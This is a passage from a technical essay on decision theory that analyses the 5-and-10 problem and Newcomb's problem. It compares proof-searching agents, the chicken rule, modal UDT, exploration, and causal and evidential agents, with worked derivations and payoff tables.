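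A limited version can still work if step 1 searches longer proofs than step 2. Suppose step 2 searches proofs of up to 10,000 characters, the correct proof about the $10 takes 1,000, and combining two conflicting payoffs into "A ≠ 10" takes another 200. Step 1 then has to search proofs of up to 11,200 characters. If step 2 could find a misleading proof about the $10, step 1 could find a proof of "A ≠ 10", and the agent would respond by taking the $10. S could verify the agent's run and prove "A = 10" too, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, it therefore contains no misleading proof that the agent could find. The designer has to know roughly how long the correct proofs are, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length.

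With an unlimited search, a consistent proof system is not enough to make the agent take the $10. Suppose the agent's system S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". S is unsound, but it is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Suppose also that step 1 checks the $10 first. S proves that S is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves that S proves "A ≠ 10". S therefore proves that step 1 will make the agent take the $10, and hence that "A ≠ 5". The real agent finds no proof of "A ≠ 10", then finds the proof of "A ≠ 5" and takes the $5. The comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* include a derivation of the general result that, with such a system, the agent takes whichever of its two actions it checks second, whatever the payoffs.

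Nobody would choose that axiom on purpose, but an agent with many beliefs may hold a false one. If an agent must choose between coffee and death, and a false belief lets it prove that it will not choose death, the chicken rule makes it choose death.

The rule also prevents the agent from proving in advance what it will choose. Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". If the agent cannot prove that it will take the $10, it also cannot prove things that depend on that choice, such as that it will be able to afford an $8 lunch afterwards.

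He also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. An agent that trusts S expects step 1 never to trigger, so deleting it looks harmless and removes the risk of a disastrous action if S is unsound. But without the rule, the edited agent might take the $5. To foresee this, the original agent would have to reason correctly about actions the edited agent does not take, which is the kind of reasoning it needed the rule for.

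An agent can learn about its choice from evidence other than its code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only just before choosing it. A brain scan that shows it picturing a 5 is then strong evidence that it will take the $5. If we extended the rule to such evidence, the agent would have to respond to the scan by taking the $10. It would then picture a 10 as well, even though such an agent pictures only the number it chooses. So the extended rule would have the agent evaluate the $10 by supposing that its mind works differently.

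### The order in which payoffs are tried

Slepnev's second step looks for one payoff for each action and stops when it finds one. Without the chicken rule, S may prove several payoffs for the same action, and the agent's choice can depend on which payoff it tries first. Benson-Tilsen worked out how, using an agent that goes down a list of possible payoffs for each action. The agent uses an oracle to check whether arithmetic proves that the action leads to the listed payoff, and records the first payoff that passes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

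For each action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. Arithmetic can prove the true payoff, so the agent records it unless a payoff earlier on the list is also provable. In that case, arithmetic proves two different payoffs for the action and so proves that the agent does not take it. Every payoff for that action is then provable, so the agent records the first one on the list.

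Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5:

1. It records 5 for the $5, because "A = 5 → U = 5" follows from the world program.
2. If arithmetic proves "A ≠ 10", it also proves "A = 10 → U = 0". The agent records 0 for the $10 and looks no further.
3. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, so "A ≠ 10" is true.
4. Arithmetic can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if "A ≠ 10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A ≠ 10" is provable.

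The agent takes the $5. The correct payoff for the $10 is also provable, but it comes further down the list.

Now suppose the agent tries 10 first for both bills. "A = 10 → U = 10" is provable from the world program, so the agent records 10 for the $10. For the $5 it records either 5 or 10. If it records 5, it takes the $10. If it records 10, the bills tie, and it takes the $10 if the tie rule favours the $10. If the tie rule favours the $5, the agent would take the $5 and get only 5, which would make the proved implication "A = 5 → U = 10" false. A sound proof system can't prove a false implication, so the agent takes the $10 under either tie rule.

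Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the result for any order in which the agent tries payoffs. Apart from ties, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both the true payoff of the $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5.

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
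| 0 | 0 | whichever bill wins ties |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

A designer who knew which bill was better could give that bill the more favourable list, but would then not need an agent. Benson-Tilsen's corollary covers a designer who knows only the possible actions and payoffs. He concludes that, for this class of agents, trying the highest payoff first for every action is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. If the payoffs have no maximum, the agent can start with a symbol for infinity. This is another form of the chicken rule, because if it were provable in arithmetic that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record infinity for that action and take an action it had proved it would not take.

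The "only" has a small exception when there is a highest payoff. Benson-Tilsen assumes in the proof that the neglected action might pay arbitrarily more, which is impossible if the other action already pays the maximum. If the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, an agent can try 10 first for the $5 bill and 5 first for the $10 bill, and take the $10 bill in a tie. It also gets the best available payoff, whatever the two bills are actually worth. This exception depends on the tie rule and has no advantage over trying the highest payoff first for both bills.

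The corollary rests on several assumptions:

- Arithmetic is sound, and the agent has an oracle for what it proves. If a proof exists, the agent therefore finds it.
- There are finitely many actions, and the agent records one payoff for each.
- The agent's order of search is part of the code it can reason about.
- The world pays the same to any two agents that take the same action.
- Arithmetic can prove the true payoff of each action.

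An agent can have access to a proof of its own choice and still choose well. If it tries 10 first for both bills and breaks ties in favor of the $10, it records 10 for the $10 whatever else arithmetic proves, and no other payoff can beat that. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen took the result as "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may have to cripple their self-knowledge, which seems too pessimistic.

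### Modal UDT

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), Slepnev found a design with no explicit chicken rule. It uses provability logic, in which □X means that Peano arithmetic proves X. The simplest version has one yes-or-no action, A, and one desirable outcome, U. The agent performs the action exactly when it can prove that doing so leads to the outcome:

A ↔ □(A → U)

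Let A be "the agent takes the $10 bill" and U be "the agent gets $10". In the ordinary problem, U holds exactly when A does, so A → U is provable and the agent takes the $10 bill. If the payoffs are swapped, U holds exactly when A is false, so A → U is equivalent to "A is false". If this were provable, the agent would take the $10 bill, making A true, so it is not provable in a sound system. The agent therefore takes the other bill, which now pays $10.

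With more actions and outcomes, the agent follows a rule that *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on Slepnev's idea, writes as a program. Lightly rewritten, it is:

```
A():
    pairs = every (a, u) for which arithmetic proves
            "A() = a → U() = u"
    if pairs is empty:  return a default action
    otherwise:          return the a from the pair with the highest u
```

This agent collects every provable payoff, whereas the 2011 agent stopped at one per action. Collecting them all amounts to trying the highest payoffs first across all actions, as Benson-Tilsen recommends in a corollary. It also makes the chicken rule implicit. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could prove that the action led to the best possible outcome, so it would take that action. Slepnev commented under his post that he could no longer remember why the explicit rule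 had been needed. The reply was that the 2011 agent needed it because it searched for only one payoff per action.

Modal UDT may still prove odd statements about the option it refuses. If it breaks ties in favor of the $10, it can prove that it will not take the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 pays $10. A commenter who noticed this explained that it is harmless because the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Another participant concluded that a designer has to eliminate only the "malignant" ones.

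The design also removes the need for an oracle in problems that provability logic can express. According to *From halting oracles to modal logic*, an ordinary program can find the formulas that describe the agent and the world and work out whether they are true. This requires a fixed, finite list of outcomes. The discussion beneath *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* considers an agent that might be living in any program. There are then infinitely many outcomes, and the agent has to use a search of limited length instead. Exact expected payoffs are often too hard to compute, so one suggestion is for the agent to look for provable lower bounds. An agent that follows EDT with probabilities over logical theories may still need an explicit chicken rule to avoid dividing by zero.

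Modal UDT and the explicit chicken rule share a defect that appears under different payoffs. Suppose the $5 bill still pays $5, but the $10 bill pays nothing if S proves that the agent will not take it, and $10 otherwise. A program that simply returns 10 gets $10, because a sound system cannot prove that the program will return anything else. The agent with the chicken rule takes the $5. Let Q be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, S proves that it does not".

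1. If S proves Q, it also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
2. The comparison of payoffs then favours the $5, so the agent could take the $10 only through the chicken rule, which fires only if S proves that it will not take it.
3. Q is therefore true if it is provable, and S can verify this.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves Q. The agent values the $10 at $0 and takes the $5.

The chicken rule stops S from proving that the agent won't take the $10. But in this problem, S can prove that if the agent takes the $10, the rule must have fired. The agent therefore evaluates taking the $10 by what would happen if the rule fired, which it never does. Modal UDT that reasons in Peano arithmetic fails in the same way. The example is contrived, since the payoff depends on what S can prove about the agent. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, both designs take the $10.

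### Exploration

An agent can prove the payoff of an untried action only if it can reason through the world program. Otherwise it has to learn from experience, and an agent that always takes the $5 has no experience of taking the $10. **Exploration** provides that experience by making the agent take each action with a small probability, epsilon. Demski and Garrabrant call this "epsilon-exploration".

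Exploration defeats the wealthy trader, who could bet against the $10 without losing money as long as the agent never took it. If the agent takes the $10 at random in one round out of 100, the trader loses about ten of those bets in every 1,000 rounds. Traders who bet on the correct payoff gain at the trader's expense, until the price is right and the agent chooses the $10 on ordinary rounds too. From then on, exploring means taking the $5, so at the same exploration rate the agent averages $9.95 per round.

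The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. Suppose it sees the result of its random draw before it chooses. On 99 rounds out of 100 it then knows that it is not exploring, and it needs to know what the $10 pays on such rounds, but it has never taken the $10 on one. The trader can therefore bet that the $10 pays nothing when the agent is not exploring, and those bets are void every time. The agent may learn exactly what the $10 pays on exploratory rounds and still take the $5 on all the others. A proof-based agent that foresees it will not explore is again certain about its own action, and that certainty caused the original problem.

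Demski and Garrabrant suggest securing this unpredictability by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This is close to a chicken rule for probabilities. A reader of the forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* asked whether an agent with such a rule could ever make a decision. The reply was that it can decide by comparing expected payoffs, but cannot prove the result beforehand. A stricter version, in which the agent takes any action that has probability zero, may achieve less. Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework due to Paul Christiano and colleagues, this version may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

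The agent also has to explore often enough to outweigh other reasons for taking the $10. In the earlier faulty-circuit example, the expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 was 10 − 0.09/q, where q was the total probability of taking it. Exploring one time in 100 raises q from 0.001 to about 0.011 and the expected payoff to about $1.80, still less than $5. Exploring one time in 20 raises the expected payoff to about $8.20, so the agent prefers the $10.

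Even frequent exploration does not help if the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth. One earlier agent considered only two universes. In the first, it never took the $10. In the second, the $10 bill paid nothing with probability 0.98, $5 with probability 0.01 and $10 with probability 0.01. If exploration makes this agent take the $10 and it receives $10, it rules out the first universe. Only the second is left, and there the next $10 bill is still worth only 0.01 × $5 + 0.01 × $10 = $0.15 on average. More trials don't change this, because the agent has no hypothesis in which the $10 reliably pays. Demski and Garrabrant claim that an exploring agent can eventually learn realistic counterfactuals, provided its hypotheses include the truth.

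Some actions are too dangerous to try. If an agent choosing between coffee and death explores by picking death one time in 100, it has an even chance of dying within 69 choices.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from random exploration, because taking an action unpredictably can have different results from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only because it is exploring, the theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer cannot predict it or treats it as an anomaly. The agent might then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy.

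### Separating the agent from the world

The 5-and-10 problem looks easy from outside because we treat the payoff as a function of the bill. A designer can give the agent the same view by replacing the call to A in the world program with an input:

```
U(x):
    if x = 10:  return 10
    if x = 5:   return 5
```

The agent calculates U(5) and U(10) and takes the $10, even if it was certain beforehand that it would take the $5, because the calculation does not use that belief. Causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, do the same thing by intervention. To evaluate an act, the agent sets it directly, cuts the links from its causes, and leaves everything upstream unchanged. In the faulty-circuit example, setting the act to "take the $10" leaves the probability of a fault at 0.0009. The expected damage is 9 cents under either act, so the $10 is worth $9.91 and the $5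 is worth $4.91.

A designer can get much the same result by leaving the agent's code out of the axioms it reasons from. The agent can still prove "A = 10 → U = 10" from the world program, but it cannot prove "A ≠ 10" because the axioms don't determine what A returns. The first step of the Löbian derivation relies on A's code, so it fails.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a third version, in which the agent reasons about altered copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions. For each action available at a decision, it considers a copy that is identical except that it takes that action immediately at the decision with that number. The agent then looks for a proof that one of these copies does best, and takes that copy's action. The copy altered to take the $10 does take it, so the "if" part of the implication is no longer false.

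One commenter on the post compared the proposal with an approach that erases information about the agent until several different agents fit the remaining description. Another worked through a version in which the agent reasons without its own source code, and concluded that it "solves the problem by reintroducing a cartesian barrier", meaning a clean division between the decision process and everything else.

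The objection is that the agent was supposed to find this boundary itself, but in the program above the designer drew it by deciding where to put x. Demski and Garrabrant call drawing the boundary "most of the work".

An agent that varies only the calls to A can go wrong if the world program U instead returns the output of B, a program written differently from A that provably gives the same answer. The agent finds no calls to vary and concludes that its choice doesn't affect its payoff. An agent that knows its own code can prove that A and B agree, and therefore that returning 10 yields 10. Benson-Tilsen granted that evaluating each possible policy separately would value the policies correctly in his setting, but he rejected this approach because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

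The discussion beneath *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* includes an attempt to draw the boundary less crudely. To evaluate an action, the agent would first assume that it takes that action. It would then add its other beliefs in a fixed order, with its own source code last, and discard any that contradicted what it had already accepted. Slepnev liked the idea of an ordering but replied that the hard part was one of the items on the list, "U except for A". Nobody knew a general way to subtract the agent's code from the world's. Nesov argued similarly that if we could find every instance of the agent in the world, in order to replace it with an equivalent one that S cannot understand, we would already have solved the problem.

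How much this matters depends on whether the designer or the agent has to find where the agent's output enters the world. If the designer can point to the one place where it does, separation makes the agent take the $10 without an oracle or random errors. An agent that has to find that place itself, or work out whether there are several, needs some other way to discover what depends on its choice.

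## The same agents tested on both problems

A CDT agent takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem but gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, so a rule that handles one problem may do badly on the other. Running the same six agents through both world programs shows which features of an agent matter in each.

### The two programs and the six agents

The world program for the 5-and-10 problem returns whatever A returns. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the act are both calls to A, which gives a causal agent more control than it should have. According to comments beneath *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a forum post from 2012, even a causal agent takes one box there, because it knows that it directly controls every call to itself. The forecast therefore has to come from a function with another name:

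```
U():
    if P() = 1:  opaque = 1,000,000
    if P() = 2:  opaque = 0
    if A() = 1:  return opaque
    if A() = 2:  return opaque + 1,000
```

P's code is an exact copy of A's, so P always returns what A returns.

The table gives the amount each agent receives. The EDT agent that is certain of its act ignores any option whose value is undefined. The unguarded proof searcher takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem, or one box in Newcomb's problem, unless it finds a proof that the alternative pays more. Both proof searchers use a sound formal system, and the unguarded one has a long search limit.

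| Agent | 5-and-10 problem | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | $10 | $1,000 |
| EDT agent with positive, sensible probabilities | $10 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT agent certain of its act | $5 or $10, whichever it expected to take | $1,000 or $1,000,000, depending on the act it expected |
| Unguarded proof searcher with a default | $5 | $1,000 |
| Proof searcher with the chicken rule | $10 | $1,000,000 |
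| Agent that replaces itself by a constant | $10 | $1,000,000 |

### A causal agent that cannot simulate itself

The 2012 post sketches a causal agent as a program. The agent runs the world program but spends only a limited number of steps on each function inside it. If a function takes too long, the agent replaces its result with an unknown. This produces a formula for the payoff in which one of the unknowns is the agent's own output. The agent then picks the output with the highest expected payoff, using fixed probabilities for the other unknowns.

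This agent can never finish simulating itself, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on. It therefore never learns its own output. In the 5-and-10 problem the formula is just U = A, which is largest when A is 10. Since the agent never learns which bill it will take, it never has a false premise from which to derive an absurd payoff.

In Newcomb's problem the agent cannot finish simulating P either, since P is a copy of it. The formula has two unknowns:

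U = 1,000,000f + 1,000b

Here f is 1 if P forecasts one box and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise. The agent treats f as independent of its choice of b, so it sets b to 1 whatever probability it gives to f being 1. P runs the same code and returns the same answer, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent's inability to predict itself protects it in the 5-and-10 problem but costs it a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. The post attributes the loss to the lack of a "correlator", a component that compares source code and could prove that P and A return the same value. A causal agent that uses a diagram of causes and effects has the same limitation. The forum post *Decision theory* explains that if this agent intervenes only on its act, it has to give the forecast a probability that does not depend on its choice.

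The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists logical independence alongside causal and probabilistic independence. When the predictor is an exact copy of the agent, the forecast is causally but not logically independent of the act. The causal agent therefore allows for a payoff of $1,001,000, which its program can never obtain. Soares and Fallenstein object to CDT because it takes such impossible combinations of act and forecast into account.

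### EDT with and without a value for each act

An EDT agent that gives both acts a reasonable probability, such as 0.5, has no trouble with either problem. In the 5-and-10 problem, it gets $10 given that it takes the $10 and $5 given that it takes the $5, so it takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box, because P has forecast one box given that it does so, and it gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it would get given that it takes both.

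The probabilities have to be sensible as well as positive. In the earlier example of the faulty circuit, the agent took the $10 mostly by malfunction, which made the $10 look worth −$80. Similar probabilities do less harm in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent expects to take one box with probability 0.001, and a fault in its own hardware causes 90 percent of those cases. P runs on other hardware, so in those cases it predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. In the other 10 percent, the program itself returns 1 and the opaque box is full. Leaving aside any damage from the fault, one box is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, while both boxes are worth about $1,000.

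The agent therefore takes one box, although it had thought this unlikely. It would prefer both boxes only if faults caused more than 99.9 percent of its one-boxing. The threshold is this high because the hidden prize is so large, not because the agent's reasoning is any better.

An EDT agent that is already certain what it will do cannot compare its options, because the value of the option it is certain not to take is undefined. If it ignores that option in Newcomb's problem, it gets $1,000 when it was certain it would take both boxes and $1,000,000 when it was certain it would take one. In the 5-and-10 problem, the same agent takes whichever bill it expected to take. Getting only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't show that EDT favours two-boxing, since the agent would have valued one-boxing at $1,000,000 if it had been able to calculate that value.

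### A spurious proof inside Newcomb's problem

The unguarded proof searcher is Demski and Garrabrant's agent with new actions and payoffs:

```
A():
    search, up to a fixed limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 2 → U() = x) and (A() = 1 → U() = y)"
        with x and y drawn from 0; 1,000; 1,000,000; 1,001,000
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 2
    otherwise:                               return 1
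```

One would expect this agent to take one box. The honest comparison is that both boxes yield $1,000 and one box yields $1,000,000, which gives the agent no reason to leave its default. But consider the sentence "two boxes yield 1,000, and one box yields 0":

Q: (A() = 2 → U() = 1,000) and (A() = 1 → U() = 0)

1. If Q is provable, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays more, and it takes both.
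2. If the agent takes both boxes, P has forecast both, so the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000. The first half of Q is true.
3. If the agent takes both boxes, "A() = 1" is false. The second half of Q is then true as well.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true, and the formal system can verify this from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent finds a proof, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

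The limit on the search makes no more difference here than it did with the two bills, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies in the same way. Q is also the only sentence that can mislead the agent. Taking both boxes always pays this agent exactly $1,000, so a sound system can prove a sentence with x greater than y only if x is $1,000. Then y must be 0, the only payoff on the list below $1,000.

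The unguarded searcher makes the same choice as the causal agent, and if the causal agent expects an empty box, both value one-boxing at $0. But the causal agent gets this figure by holding the forecast fixed, whereas the searcher gets it from a conditional whose "if" part is false. Two changes to the example distinguish the two agents.

One option is to make taking both boxes the default. The searcher then takes one box if it can prove that one box pays more. It can find a non-spurious proof of this from the world program, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The causal agent has no default and still takes both.

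The other is to replace the $1,000 in the transparent box with a bill for $500 that anyone who takes both boxes has to pay. Taking one box is now better by $500 whatever the forecast, so the causal agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Suppose the searcher still takes one box by default, and its list of payoffs includes −1,000 and −500. It can prove "two boxes yield −500, and one box yields −1,000" by the same five steps. It then takes both boxes and loses $500, which no decision theory recommends.

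*Decision Theories*, a 2012 post about a tournament between programs that can read each other's code, describes a repair that helps with the 5-and-10 problem but not with Newcomb's problem. The designer gives the agent the payoff table and lets it prove only how the other program's output depends on its own. In the 5-and-10 problem there is no other program, so the agent reads both payoffs from the table and takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem the agent (A) still has to prove how the predictor's (P's) forecast depends on its choice. If A takes both boxes, the sentence "if A takes one box, P forecasts both" is true because its "if" part is false. If A proves this sentence, it looks up the payoff for taking one box when P forecasts both, finds $0, and takes both boxes. The post warns that such an agent could also defect against its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

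### Two lemmas for one-boxing

If the system S used by the searcher with the chicken rule proves that the searcher will not take some action, the searcher immediately takes that action. Otherwise, it compares payoffs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev shows in two lemmas that this agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000".

If A returns 1, P also returns 1 because it has the same code. The program then puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box and returns that amount. If A returns 2, P also returns 2, so the program leaves the opaque box empty and returns 0 + 1,000. S can follow both calculations without knowing how A decides. Slepnev's own program calls A both times, so S does not even have to compare the code of A and P.

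**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose S also proved "A = 1 → U = 0". By Lemma 1, if A returned 1, U would then return both 0 and 1,000,000. Since U returns only one number, S could prove that A does not return 1. The agent would find that proof in its first step and respond by returning 1. S would then have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. The same argument excludes a second payoff for taking both boxes. If S proved, say, "A = 2 → U = 2,000,000", it could also prove "A ≠ 2", and the agent would respond by returning 2.

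So the agent finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both. It takes one box, and since P does the same, U returns 1,000,000. The implication about taking both boxes now has a false "if" part, as the spurious implications did, but Lemma 2 ensures that S assigns no other payoff to taking both.

The two lemmas deal with different difficulties. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent needs Lemma 2, which blocks Q. The counterpart of Lemma 1 there is the undisputed claim that each bill is worth its face value. In Newcomb's problem, Lemma 1 makes the agent take one box because it lets the forecast vary with the act. A causal decision theorist can accept both lemmas as mathematics and still deny that the implications in Lemma 1 are the right ones to compare. The chicken rule doesn't affect that disagreement.

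### Replacing the agent by a constant

The last agent in the table runs the world program instead of searching for proofs. For each available action, it replaces every occurrence of itself in the program with that action, then runs the program and notes the result. In the 5-and-10 problem, the results are 5 and 10. In Newcomb's problem, it recognises P as a copy of its own code and replaces that too, so the results are 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both.

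In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev conceded that his proof search added little to this simpler method. The exception is the case described earlier, where the world program calls a differently written program that provably gives the same answer.

*Controlling Constant Programs* analyses that exception for Newcomb's problem, using a P that does not resemble A. An agent that replaces only what it recognises then changes the act but not the forecast. If P simulates the agent, the agent cannot run P to find the forecast, because the simulation would never end. The agent can tell only that taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever the opaque box contains, so it takes both and gets $1,000. The chicken-rule agent still takes one box if S can prove that P and A return the same value.

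The 5-and-10 problem becomes trivial when the designer gives the world program an input for the agent's action. If the designer of Newcomb's problem adds such an input and connects it only to the act, the agent compares the two possible inputs while holding the forecast fixed, so it two-boxes. *Controlling Constant Programs* warns that people are tempted to favour the dependence shown by an explicit input over the dependence through the predictor. For the agent to get the million, the designer must also connect the input to the forecast, which already assumes the one-boxer's answer.

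Soares and Fallenstein also consider an imperfect predictor, in a prisoner's dilemma where the opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, the expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and that of defecting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent can calculate these values by replacement if the opponent's program calls the agent's code and then sometimes reverses the answer. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen when the opponent's program is only correlated with the agent's and never refers to it. Replacement doesn't help in that case, because the opponent's program contains no occurrence of the agent to replace.

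### How the two problems differ

Four differences account for most of the table:

| | 5-and-10 problem | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's output enters the world program | In the act | In the act and the forecast |
| Whose model of the agent causes the difficulty | The agent's own | The predictor's |
| Is the best act in dispute? | No | Yes |
| Value of the act not taken | Everyone agrees on it, but the agent may be unable to derive it | EDT and CDT each define it, but they can give different values |

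In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the 5-and-10 problem has one agent-shaped piece to cut out of the world. Newcomb's problem has several, and the agent has to decide which to cut out together. The causal agent cuts out only the act, while the replacement agent cuts out every copy it recognises. In the 5-and-10 problem, both agents cut out the same piece, so both take the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control", with that control falling off sharply for programs that are merely similar. But they do not know how such control would work. This matters much more for Newcomb's problem than for the 5-and-10 problem, which has no second program that could resemble the agent.

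Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's model of the agent. The causal agent in the table knows nothing about its own output, but it still loses the million because the predictor P runs the same code. In the 5-and-10 problem, the error starts with what the agent can deduce about itself. An agent without that knowledge takes the $10, as the causal agent does when its simulation fails.

The difference in the last row is easiest to see by asking what an agent that takes both boxes would have got by taking only the opaque one. Under CDT the opaque box stays empty, so the result is $0. Under UDT the forecast changes with the choice, so the result is $1,000,000. Both calculations are straightforward once we have chosen what to hold fixed. In the 5-and-10 problem, everyone agrees that an agent that takes the $5 would have got $10 by taking the $10. The difficulty is finding a method of reasoning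 by which an agent that already knows it takes the $5 can reach that conclusion.

Soares and Fallenstein show that using proofs to find an agent's best action can fail when the agent's output is fixed. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. We search for its best action by trying the highest payoff first and, for each payoff, considering Med before High. Because we can prove that the program does not return Med, we can also prove that returning Med would yield 3, so we wrongly conclude that Med is the best action. The same search works for an agent that bases its own decision on the results, because trying the highest payoff first then acts as an implicit chicken rule.

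A reader of Slepnev's post suggested identifying reliable implications by checking whether they can be proved without the agent's code. This works in the 5-and-10 problem, where "A = 10 → U = 10" follows from the world program alone, whereas "A = 10 → U = 0" requires using the agent's code to prove that it does not take the $10. The reader suspected that the test might also reject some good implications, and it does so in Newcomb's problem with a differently written predictor. To prove that one box yields $1,000,000, the agent has to use its own code to show that A and P agree, so the test would exclude that proof.

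An agent can do well on either problem and badly on the other. The causal agent gets $10 in the 5-and-10 problem but only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. The unguarded searcher does the reverse when it is programmed to default to the higher-numbered action. In the 5-and-10 problem its default is 10, so the spurious proof leads it to take the $5. In Newcomb's problem its default is 2, for both boxes, so it finds the non-spurious proof in favour of one box and gets $1,000,000.

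### Exploration when somebody predicts the agent

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that sometimes takes the $10 at random learns that it pays $10. This is still true when the agent starts taking the $10 every time, because the payoff doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choice. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on how the agent chooses.

Demski and Garrabrant's security guard example shows how random exploration can mislead an agent. The agent is applying for a job as a guard, and the interviewer can foresee a policy of stealing but not a random theft. Suppose the job pays $1,000 and the agent could steal something worth $200. If it normally works honestly but steals once at random, it ends up with $1,200, so it learns from exploration that stealing pays $200 more than honesty. But if it adopts stealing as its policy, the interviewer sees this in its code and does not hire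 it, so it gets nothing.

The job corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and the theft to the extra $1,000. The guard already has the job when it decides whether to steal, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see what the opaque box contains. In both cases, the exploratory act shows what happens when the agent departs from a policy that somebody else has already predicted, but not what would happen under a different policy.

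How badly exploration misleads the agent in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's random choices. Suppose the agent departs from its usual choice in one round out of 100. If the predictor has access to the same random numbers, its forecast always matches the agent's choice, including in those rounds. If the predictor has its own random numbers, the forecast and the choice vary independently.

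| | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Separate numbers, agent usually takes both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Separate numbers, agent usually takes one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |

With shared random numbers, the agent learns to take one box. With separate numbers, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either habit. An agent that compares its acts while its habit stays the same therefore learns from exploration to take both, which is the causal agent's policy. It then averages about $11,000 a round instead of about $990,000.

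A reader made a similar proposal in the discussion beneath *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, suggesting that the agent should reason as if every agent, including itself, had a small chance of being swapped for one that acts at random. No act would then have probability zero, so a proof that the agent takes both boxes could not make taking one box look worthless. Slepnev replied that this works if the agent and the predictor's copy are always swapped together, but he thought that assumption too strong. He doubted that independent swaps would work, and the figures above support him. Random errors are enough to give each bill its correct value, but in Newcomb's problem the designer also has to decide whether the agent and the copy share the errors, which amounts to deciding whether the forecast varies with the act.

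### Is the $1,000 a mistake?

A causal decision theorist would count only the unguarded searcher's $5 as a failure, though a reader who compares only the payoffs in the table would also count the causal agent's $1,000. The causal agent faced an empty opaque box, so $1,000 was the most it could get, whereas the unguarded searcher could have taken $10.

Judging the agents by their payoffs relies on a claim that Schwarz attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperating with a perfect copy, but acknowledge that many decision theorists think it rational to defect. Nobody makes a comparable case for taking the $5. The payoffs are therefore enough to show that the unguarded searcher fails the 5-and-10 problem, but to decide whether the causal agent fails Newcomb's problem,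 we also need an argument about which kind of dependence matters.

*Two-boxing is irrational* makes an argument of that kind about an agent that already believes it will take both boxes. According to the paper, the only aim that could justify this choice is to get more than the agent would get if it took one box. The paper argues that an aim about what would happen can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it yields an aim about what will happen. It concludes that the two-boxer has no aim of the second kind.

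This argument creates a difficulty in the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that knows it is taking the $5 knows that it will get $5, and it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. We object that it would have got $10 by taking the other bill, but that is also a claim about what would have happened. If such claims don't matter on their own once an agent knows its choice, a one-boxer who accepts the argument needs another way to explain why taking the $5 is a mistake.

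## Why the two problems are confused, and how to tell which one is present

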